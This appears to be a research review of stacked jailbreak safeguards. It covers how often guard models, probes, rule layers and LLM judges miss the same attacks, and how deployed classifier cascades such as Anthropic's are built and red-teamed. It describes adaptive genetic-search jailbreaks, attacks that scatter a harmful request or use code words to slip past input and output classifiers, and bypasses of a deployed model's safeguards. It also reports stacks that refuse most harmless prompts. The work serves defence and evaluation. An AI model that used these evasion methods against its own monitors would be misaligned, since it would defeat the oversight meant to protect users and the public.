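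| Safeguard | Prompts blocked | Attack success | φ with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle-layer probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |

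Neither the likelihood filter nor the early-layer probe blocked any prompts, so both passed on the target's own answers, and their φ with each other is exactly 1. Without the control, a reader might wrongly conclude that the text filter and the probe share a large blind spot.

The same problem affects most of the other pairs. In 18 of the 21 pairs, at most one safeguard changes how the target generates its answer. For these, Alotaibi and Ahmed could predict each pair's φ to within 0.04 from how closely each safeguard's misses matched those of the target with no safeguard. The correlations thus measured how little each safeguard did, and gave almost no information about whether the two mechanisms overlapped. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend also testing the target with no safeguard in any such comparison.

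Excluding the guard, prompts succeeded 72% of the time against the safeguard the search had targeted and 70% of the time against the others. The transfer rate was this high mostly because four of the seven safeguards hardly changed anything, which left the attacker little to adapt to. It is therefore weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than such a rate would normally be.

A high block rate can overstate how much a safeguard helps. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test on Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its φ with no safeguard was 0.97, so nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but had a φ of 0.52, so it stopped many more attacks that would have worked.

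### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed next combined the safeguards under the any-flag rule and used the genetic search to attack the whole stack. The prediction in the table below is the share of requests on which every safeguard failed when attacked alone. A developer could calculate this share without testing the stack.

| Stack | Predicted success | Measured success | Best single member |
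|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

In all five stacks without the guard, more attacks got through than predicted. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The stack of six improved on its best member by about seven percentage points, compared with a predicted 17.

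Multiplying the six miss rates would have given a far more optimistic figure, 14%. Most of that apparent protection comes from counting the target's own refusals six times, since each miss rate already includes them. Six safeguards that did nothing would each have a miss rate of 74%, and their product would be 16%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the members. For the pairs, chance may explain much of it. The genetic search is random, so it sometimes fails on a request where another attempt would succeed. The prediction counts a request only if every separate search succeeded on it, so a chance failure in any one search lowers the prediction. If two runs with no safeguard each succeed on 74% of requests, and their outcomes have a correlation (φ) of 0.62, both succeed on only 67%. The prediction for the two probes is also 67%, but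 the probes together let through 75%, about as much as no safeguard.

The full stack, including the guard, let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard alone. That difference is far too small to show whether the other six members helped. On Llama 2, the six members other than the guard together let through 6.3% of attempts, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests. The priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five added no measurable protection.

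The first version of the paper found the reverse. Its separate tests predicted that 19% of attacks would get past all six members, but the direct attack never succeeded because the search found no prompt that all six accepted. The later version started its searches from prompts that already worked on the bare target. It also set the thresholds using outside text, which made the token-anomaly filter in particular much more permissive. Because both changed, it isn't clear how much each contributed to the reversal. A stack that has withstood one search may still fail against a better-prepared search or after its thresholds change.

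### Harmless prompts

The stack affected harmless prompts much more than attacks. Vicuna on its own refused 8% of the 100 harmless prompts. When safeguards were added one at a time, the share that received no answer stayed at 8% with either text filter, but rose to 26% with the guard model or the middle-layer probe and to 39% with the priming prompt. The probe's threshold was meant to block only 1% of harmless text, but the benchmark's harmless prompts resemble harmful ones much more than ordinary instructions do.

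The assembled stack refused 83% of the harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the prompts were refused with at least one of them. Independent refusals would have given 81%, so the overlap should have reduced unnecessary refusals, as the formula for false alarms suggests. But the stack also refused 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused by itself. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to the priming prompt and the aggregator, which both change how the target answers and together cause refusals that neither causes alone. On 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack refused all but two, while the model without safeguards refused 16%.

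Adding six safeguards to the guard gave no measurable extra protection against the genetic search and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 26% to 83%. The added safeguards might help more against the attacker model, since the priming prompt alone limited its success rate to 7%, but Alotaibi and Ahmed report results against that attack only for individual safeguards.

### Static attacks give a better picture

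Stacked safeguards look much more useful when the attacker does not adapt and each safeguard is effective alone. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of defenses on the same 100 harmful requests, using attacks selected for success against undefended models. As filters on the target's output, Llama Guard reduced attack success by 67% and another guard model, WildGuard, by 71%. Together they reduced it by 84%. If they had failed independently, the reduction would have been roughly 90%, but the second guard still stopped about half of the attacks that the first let through. With four guard models, the reduction reached only 88%.

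These percentages are averages over five attacks and two target models, so the comparison with independence is approximate. Luo and Han also tested a larger stack, with two classifiers on the input, a step that modifies the prompt, and three guard models on the output. It stopped every attack on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and rejected 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts, far below the 83% that Alotaibi and Ahmed found. The two sets of harmless prompts differ, but the gap suggests that heavy over-refusal depends on which safeguards are combined and is not inevitable with several layers. Luo and Han chose the best defenses for each stage separately and warn that defenses at different stages may interact.

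Xin, Chen and colleagues likewise report in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one safety filter. Under the any-flag rule, known techniques would therefore rarely get past all the filters. An attacker who adapts to the filters could succeed more often, as the guard model's rise from 3% to 19% illustrates.

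### When the defenses are strong

With no safeguard on Llama 2, the genetic search succeeded on only about 15 of 100 requests, which left few failures for measuring correlation. Agreement between pairs of the three undefended runs had φ values of 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, which are too far apart to serve as a baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that after two runs the control was 0.50 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to clearly confirm the Vicuna result. With the two lower values from the third run, the control no longer supported that conclusion.

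The full stack of safeguards on Llama 2 blocked all 300 attempts, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. Llama 2 alone refused half of the benchmark's harmless prompts and 88% of those from OR-Bench. Because almost nothing gets through in this setting, whether harmful or harmless, the experiment can't show whether the safeguards complement one another.

The safeguards that developers most want to combine are thus the hardest to study this way. Alotaibi and Ahmed consider it an open problem to find a method that still works when the safeguards are effective. Their study includes only one guard model, so it could not measure how often two guard models miss the same prompt. It also covers only single-turn jailbreaks, and both of its target models date from 2023 and are far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

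## Which differences between classifiers reduce shared misses?

Classifiers can differ in their training data, vendor, architecture or mechanism (the basic way they reach a verdict). So far, combining mechanisms has shown the clearest benefit. Yang found that language-model judges and fixed text-matching rules rarely missed the same harmful action, while two language-model judges often did, even when they came from different companies. The seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked also had different mechanisms, but most stopped too few attacks to show whether this reduced shared misses.

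### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang assembled 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as commands that delete data or expose passwords. A safe system should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about the other 180. The rule layer consists of 174 text patterns and uses no language model. The four judges are the general chat models Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. The older Opus 4.8 answered almost half of the Opus batches. The judges saw each action without its human-written description, because the descriptions often named the threat.

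A layer could also refer an action to a human reviewer. Yang counts a referral as a catch in the lenient count and as a miss in the strict count, which is the right one to use if there is no reviewer. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% under the lenient count and 9.8% under the strict one.

Under the lenient count, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. They both missed 29 of the same actions, or 5.2% (φ about 0.43), compared with about 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. The rules missed more than either judge, at 13.4%, but the rules and Opus both missed only 7 actions, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Pairing Opus with the rules instead of Haiku therefore cut the joint misses by about three quarters.

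### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To compare stacks of different sizes, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of independent layers. If k independent layers each miss a share g of harmful actions, all of them miss a share gᵏ. Solving for k gives:

multiplication-equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates, which for two members is √(p₁p₂). Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5%, so g is 0.105 and the result is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.3 layers. For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, which gives ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 4.38 / 2.13, or about 2.1 layers. This is slightly above 2 because the rules and Opus failed together a little less often than two independent layers would.

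The lowest possible result for a pair is 1 only when both members have the same miss rate. For the earlier pair of classifiers that miss 5% and 50% of attacks, where the worse one adds nothing, the formula still gives 1.6. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value next to each result. These are the figures under the strict count:

| Stack | Harmful actions missed by every member | Equivalent layers | Lowest possible |
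|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 27 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 10 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 14 | 2.03 | 1.09 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

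The rules combined with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. The median φ was 0.01 between the rules and a judge and 0.43 between two judges.

### What an extra member catches

The three Claude judges all missed the same 32 actions under the strict count. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these, and the rules caught 28. On their own, GPT-5.5 had a miss rate of 9.8% and the rules had one of 13.9%, so accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to which one to add.

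A more extreme case is the pack of extra rules described earlier, which improved the rule layer but added nothing to the judges. Nearly all of its new catches were in one collection of actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A classifier can therefore improve a good deal without improving the ensemble, if the improvement is on inputs that the other members already classify correctly. The pack's result comes from fewer than 20 new catches, so it doesn't show that extra rules are usually redundant. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had missed.

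### Limits of the rule layer

Yang's 1,119 actions come from three collections, and the rule layer's developers, who include Yang, had tuned or patched it on two of them. The layer missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of those two. In the third, which covers cloud accounts, software deployment and similar topics that the rules did not target, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (53%). At that rate, adding the rule layer to a judge would only about halve the judge's misses, even if the two missed actions independently.

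The patches don't seem to explain the low correlation. Yang repeated the analysis on the patched collection with the pre-patch rules, and the pairs of rules and judges measured 1.67 to 1.74 layers, compared with 1.66 to 1.82 with the patches.

The results also don't prove that the rules and judges fail independently. Yang tried to show that a miss by the rules changes the odds of a miss by a judge by less than a factor of two in either direction. He couldn't show this for any of the four judges, mostly because the rules and a judge so rarely missed the same action. For GPT-5.5, the data are consistent with a miss by the rules multiplying the odds by anything from a third to ten. Within each collection, the uncertainty ranges for the rule pairs and the judge pairs also overlap, so the difference between them is clear only when the three collections are combined.

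The advantage of pairing the rules with a judge, rather than pairing two judges, was smaller on data from another team. Yang ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky scripts from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The rules missed 77% of the scripts, and the judges missed 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 means that the misses overlap as much as possible and 1 means that they are independent, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the original data. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19.

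No attacker in Yang's data adapted to any of these layers. Someone who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judges to catch it. Mixing mechanisms might still make the attack harder, since the command would also have to get past a judge, but we can't estimate how much harder from these data.

It is also unclear why the judges' misses coincide. The difficulty of the actions explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it. Actions with encoded or indirect commands fooled two judges at once less often than plain ones did. This is only weak evidence that the judges don't share a weakness for disguised commands, because few of the disguised actions fooled any two judges.

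### Do different vendors help?

Buying classifiers from several companies is probably the easiest way to diversify an ensemble, but Yang concludes that using different vendors did not restore independence. In Yang's main data, pairs that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers under the strict count, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude judges. However, Yang had collected the GPT-5.5 verdicts earlier and under different conditions. In a better-documented test, pairs that combined a DeepSeek model with one of the other four judges were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges.

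Results for model judges on other tasks are similar. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation (φ) between their errors was 0.39. It was only 0.047 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. The models in each of the three most correlated pairs were from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family didn't help either.

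The "two effective votes" in Kohli's title come from a formula that survey researchers use when they sample people in groups, such as households, whose members tend to resemble one another. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, the formula gives an effective number of about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6, if the average correlation stays the same. But the formula describes the variance of the judges' average error, which matters for a vote and not directly for an any-flag ensemble. A more relevant result for an any-flag ensemble is that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong. By Yang's formula, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 layers, so each of the seven judges beyond the second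 added only a little.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and 0.60 on a safety dataset. Changing the vendor made no visible difference among models of this strength. Across all six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 between three Gemini models.

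Two larger studies compared models on multiple-choice questions instead of using them as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on one public leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

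After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other factors, being from the same company increased this agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. Models from different companies can also be closely related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

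These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, while φ measures how often they fail on the same questions, so the percentages can't be converted into φ. A safety classifier that misses an attack has only one possible wrong answer, so any two that miss it agree. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes models alike than about how often two classifiers would miss the same attack.

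### Stronger models make more similar errors

In both of Kim and colleagues' datasets, more accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they had different developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They compare the probabilities that two models give to each answer and calculate:

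similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. The measure is 0 for such a pair and positive for models that agree more often. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions accounted for little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

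Developers who combine the best available models may therefore get less diversity than those who combine weaker ones. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models had an average error correlation (φ) of only 0.07 with five small open models, compared with more than 0.4 among themselves. Part of this drop comes from different error rates, since φ can't exceed about 0.49 when one model errs on 11% of items and the other on 34%, as these did on average. But 0.07 is still far below that limit.

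As a rough calculation under the any-flag rule, suppose two safety classifiers each miss 11% of attacks and have a φ of 0.42. Then 5.3% of attacks would get past both. If a classifier that misses 34% replaces one of them and φ drops to 0.07, 4.8% would get past both. The replacement would be about as useful despite missing three times as many attacks, just as Yang's rules were more useful than a second judge. But a weaker classifier is also likely to block more harmless inputs, because under the any-flag rule its flag alone is enough to block an input.

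Such mixtures look less useful when judged by majority vote. On Hossain and colleagues' general dataset, a vote among all eleven models was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a vote among just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok, despite those three models' highly correlated errors. On the safety dataset, the eleven-model vote was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

### Antivirus engines

Vendor diversity has worked much better in antivirus software. The engines in these studies look for signatures, patterns that each vendor has derived from known malicious programs. *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) covers 1,599 malicious programs that a network of decoy computers captured over 178 days in 2008. The researchers submitted each program to 32 engines every day for about a month through VirusTotal, a website that scans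 files with many vendors' products.

No single engine detected every program on every day, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did under the any-flag rule. One of those 91 pairs consisted of two free products. In total, 163 pairs (33%) beat the best single engine.

The benefit of pairing depended on how accurate both engines were. Gashi and colleagues sorted most of the engines into groups, including 14 strong ones that missed less than 0.6% and six weak ones that missed 23% to 98%. About half of the pairs of strong engines missed nothing, compared with 13% of the pairs that combined a strong engine with a weak one. Of the 15 pairs of weak engines, 14 still missed at least 10%. Some engines gained nothing from a particular partner because it missed everything they missed.

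A follow-up study, *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), removed the six weakest engines, which no sensible administrator would choose, and tested larger groups of the remaining 26.

| Engines in the group | Number of possible groups | Share that detected everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0% |
| 2 | 325 | 25% |
| 3 | 2,600 | 52% |
| 4 | 14,950 | 73% |
| 5 | 65,780 | 87% |
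| 10 | 5,311,735 | 99.9% |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 100% |

No program got past 15 engines on the same day, so any group of 15 would have caught every program. Detection improved steadily from two engines to five, whereas in Kohli's panel the judges after the fifth added almost nothing.

The difference is probably because many of the engines' misses depended on timing. An engine misses a new program until its vendor writes a signature for it, and vendors work at different speeds. Gashi and colleagues also found that engines often stopped detecting a program they had caught before, perhaps because the vendor had deleted a signature that caused false alarms. In one example, two engines each lost and regained the same program several times within a month, but both missed it on only one day. Language models learn from largely similar text, so there is less reason to expect them to miss different inputs.

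Even so, some of the same programs were hard for different engines, which is the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) analyzes the same data and reports that a few programs were about as hard for the ten best engines as for all 32.

The antivirus results are probably too optimistic as a guide to safety classifiers. VirusTotal passed on poorly detected files to all the vendors, so testing helped the engines catch up. Many of the 1,599 programs were slightly altered copies of one another, with 1,054 belonging to 81 families. The tests included no harmless files, so they don't show how many false alarms a group of five engines would raise. The programs came from real attackers, but nobody designed them to get past a particular group of engines.

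### Prompts, training runs and architecture

Developers can also make several classifiers out of one model by giving each copy different instructions. This barely reduced shared errors in either study of judges. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answer options and added randomness to the models' outputs, and the effective number of judges stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average φ from 0.39 to 0.46. Hossain and colleagues had five open models judge pairs of answers in two ways, choosing one directly or rating both first. Judges that used the same method were no more correlated than judges that used different ones.

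Training the same model twice with different random seeds does little to reduce shared misses. When Hossain and colleagues did this with a judge built on the open model Qwen, the two versions' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different open models. The errors of the two versions of one small model were still less correlated than those of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. Small models probably make more random errors, which lowers the correlation without making them more useful in an ensemble.

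There is less evidence about architecture. On Kim and colleagues' second leaderboard, models with the same base architecture agreed on their wrong answers about eight percentage points more often than models with different ones. This effect was slightly larger than that of coming from the same company. But many of the models on that leaderboard are modified versions of the same open model, so those that share an architecture usually share training too. Goel and colleagues looked at models built on Mamba, an architecture quite different from the transformer used in most language models. Their preliminary conclusion was that changing the architecture may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

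In all of these comparisons, the model is still a general language model that reads text. Switching to a probe that reads activations would be a larger change, closer to switching from judges to rules. Some companies already combine probes with text classifiers.

### Different attacks in the training data

Classifiers can also differ in the types of attack they train on, and the case for specialists depends on this difference. No published study appears to have isolated its effect on joint misses. A direct test would compare two ensembles built from the same base model and trained on the same harmless prompts. Each member of the first would train on a different type of attack, while each member of the second would train on the same number of examples drawn from all the types. Researchers would measure how often all members of each ensemble miss the same input, for both the trained types and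 new ones.

Existing experiments include parts of this design. Cornacchia and colleagues gave four experts the same harmless prompts and different attacks, but did not compare them with an ensemble trained on mixed attacks. Mo and colleagues compared specialists with a generalist trained on the same data, but they evaluated complete systems and did not measure how often the specialists' misses coincided. The studies of judges don't provide these comparisons, because they mostly use general models not trained on particular attacks. Kohli leaves open whether specialist training would make judges' errors more independent, and Yang says a classifier trained for the task has yet to be tested.

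Training two specialists on different attacks could reduce their shared misses. It changes what each one detects, so they might differ in the way Yang's rules and judges did. But specialists that start from the same model still process text in the same way, and on an attack unlike either one's training data, both may rely only on what they inherited from that model.

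## What have deployed layered systems shown?

Developers of commercial language models divide detection among classifiers by domain of harm, by the part of an exchange each classifier reads (such as the prompt or the response), or by both. They have published a fair amount about how well whole systems resist attack, but much less about how often the classifiers inside them miss the same input.

### Domains and positions

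Anthropic's biology and cyber classifiers each have their own rules. Anthropic wants the cyber classifiers to block clearly harmful uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals also do, such as writing exploits. The cyber classifiers also block many low-risk requests as a safety margin. They aren't meant to cover most fraud, scams and financial crime. Other classifiers cover some of the excluded activities, and Anthropic doesn't consider the rest harmful.

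According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the cyber safeguards form a cascade. A probe screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result as one input in deciding whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, so a user whose request is wrongly blocked usually gets a weaker answer instead of none. Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic said in August 2026 that these safeguards still block professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

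*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's 2025 system cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent describe a similar arrangement. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns a high-harm topic such as biology, and if it does, a second classifier that uses more compute judges it. As in any cascade, a disguised request may never reach the second classifier. Google DeepMind had also announced plans for layered defenses by mid-2025, according to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025).

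### A gap between input and output classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were a pair of specialists, one that read the prompt and one that read only the response. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what to allow. Anthropic reports that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

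Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic later found two kinds of attack that got past this pair. In one, the prompt scatters pieces of a harmful request through innocent material, and the model puts them together. In the other, the model answers in code words that look harmless without the prompt. Each classifier could judge its own text reasonably and still miss the attack, because the harm was visible only when the prompt and response were read together.

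Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. This did little to reassure Cunningham and colleagues, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that degrade the answers less.

They solved this with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the prompt and then checks the response in that context as the model generates it. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when given the whole exchange.

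To compare the designs, Anthropic offered rewards to red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it worked on more than five questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two against the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

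These counts are so small that if both designs had the same underlying rate, a result this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read responses than the old output classifier did, so the added context was not the only improvement. Pooling it with two later systems that also read whole exchanges gives eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. A gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, but the later systems had newer classifiers and faced partly different questions.

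The attacks are better evidence that merging the input and output classifiers closed a gap. An output classifier can't detect that an apparent food flavoring is really a dangerous chemical if only the prompt reveals it. Dividing detection by position therefore left classifiers without information they needed. Dividing it by domain need not cause this problem, since a biology classifier and a cyber classifier can both read the whole exchange.

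### Making the system cheaper

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues turned it into a cascade. A first classifier read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a second, which needed about three times as much compute per exchange. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 1/3 + 0.1, or 0.43 units, on average, and the first classifier accounts for 77% of that.

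They then replaced the first stage with a probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations from all the model's layers at each token (a word or piece of a word). They estimate that on a 27-billion-parameter open model, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Because the probe adds almost no compute and escalated only 5.5% of traffic, total compute falls to about 0.055 units, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction they report.

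Training the probe was harder than training an ordinary classifier because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. The opening of a harmful exchange is often harmless, and standard training would penalize the probe for scoring it correctly. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, which prevents a single odd token from triggering a block. They then weight the training error at each position t by:

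w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Here z̄_t is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. Positions the probe scores as harmless get little weight, so a low score early in a harmful exchange is barely penalized. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight. The probe let through the most attacks without either step and the fewest with both.

### Combining two kinds of signal

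When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines its score with that of a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Each z is a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the estimated probability of harm. If the probe gives 0.9 and the text classifier 0.2, the logits are 2.20 and −1.39, and the combined probability is 0.64. If the text classifier gives 0.05 instead, the combined probability falls to 0.47. Confident scores therefore count for more than uncertain ones, but unlike under the any-flag rule, either classifier can outweigh the other.

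Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe combined with a Haiku classifier on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. They set every classifier and combination to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, almost matching the Haiku classifier. The two together did substantially better than either alone. Combining the Haiku classifier with a smaller text classifier helped only modestly.

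The likely explanation is that the probe and the text classifier make different errors. Their scores had a lower rank correlation than those of the two text classifiers, so they differed more in which exchanges they scored as most suspicious. Because all three were trained on the same kind of data, the difference probably comes from the probe reading activations instead of text. This agrees with Yang's finding that combining mechanisms reduces shared misses more than adding another language-model judge.

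The evidence has some weaknesses. Rank correlation covers all the scores, including those of attacks that both classifiers easily catch, so two classifiers could rank attacks quite differently and still miss the same few. Cunningham and colleagues also chose each pair's best weights on the same exchanges they used to measure its performance, although equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

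It is also unclear how well the probe's advantage would hold up under an adaptive attack. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the genetic search got all its prompts past a probe at a middle layer, although that probe was simpler and the model was much smaller.

A cascade also misses more attacks when its stages make different errors, because both stages must flag an attack to stop it. If each stage misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19% when their misses are independent and 10% when they are identical. Anthropic limits this problem by making the probe escalate readily. The system escalates over 100 exchanges for every one it refuses.

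### Red-teaming and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
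| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no method that worked on all eight questions. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities in the same number of queries, so these results can't show that adding the probe made the system safer. They do suggest that the large cut in compute did not make it much weaker.

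The lack of a universal jailbreak is also only moderately reassuring. Nobody in the reward program found one for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

The final system's refusal rate comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the probe doesn't seem responsible for most of that drop, because the paper's own version of the original design refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

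In testing, Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could act as jailbreaks. Such a bug can make all the classifiers fail together. If it keeps part of an exchange from reaching them, differences in how they make decisions give no protection.

### Outside tests

In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI, working with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, found that a layered pipeline that stopped conventional attacks often failed against an attack that targeted its layers one after another. Cunningham and colleagues thank the institute, FAR.AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking versions of Anthropic's system, but their paper doesn't report the results of those tests.

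Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and the bypass reached only the safety margin. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong.

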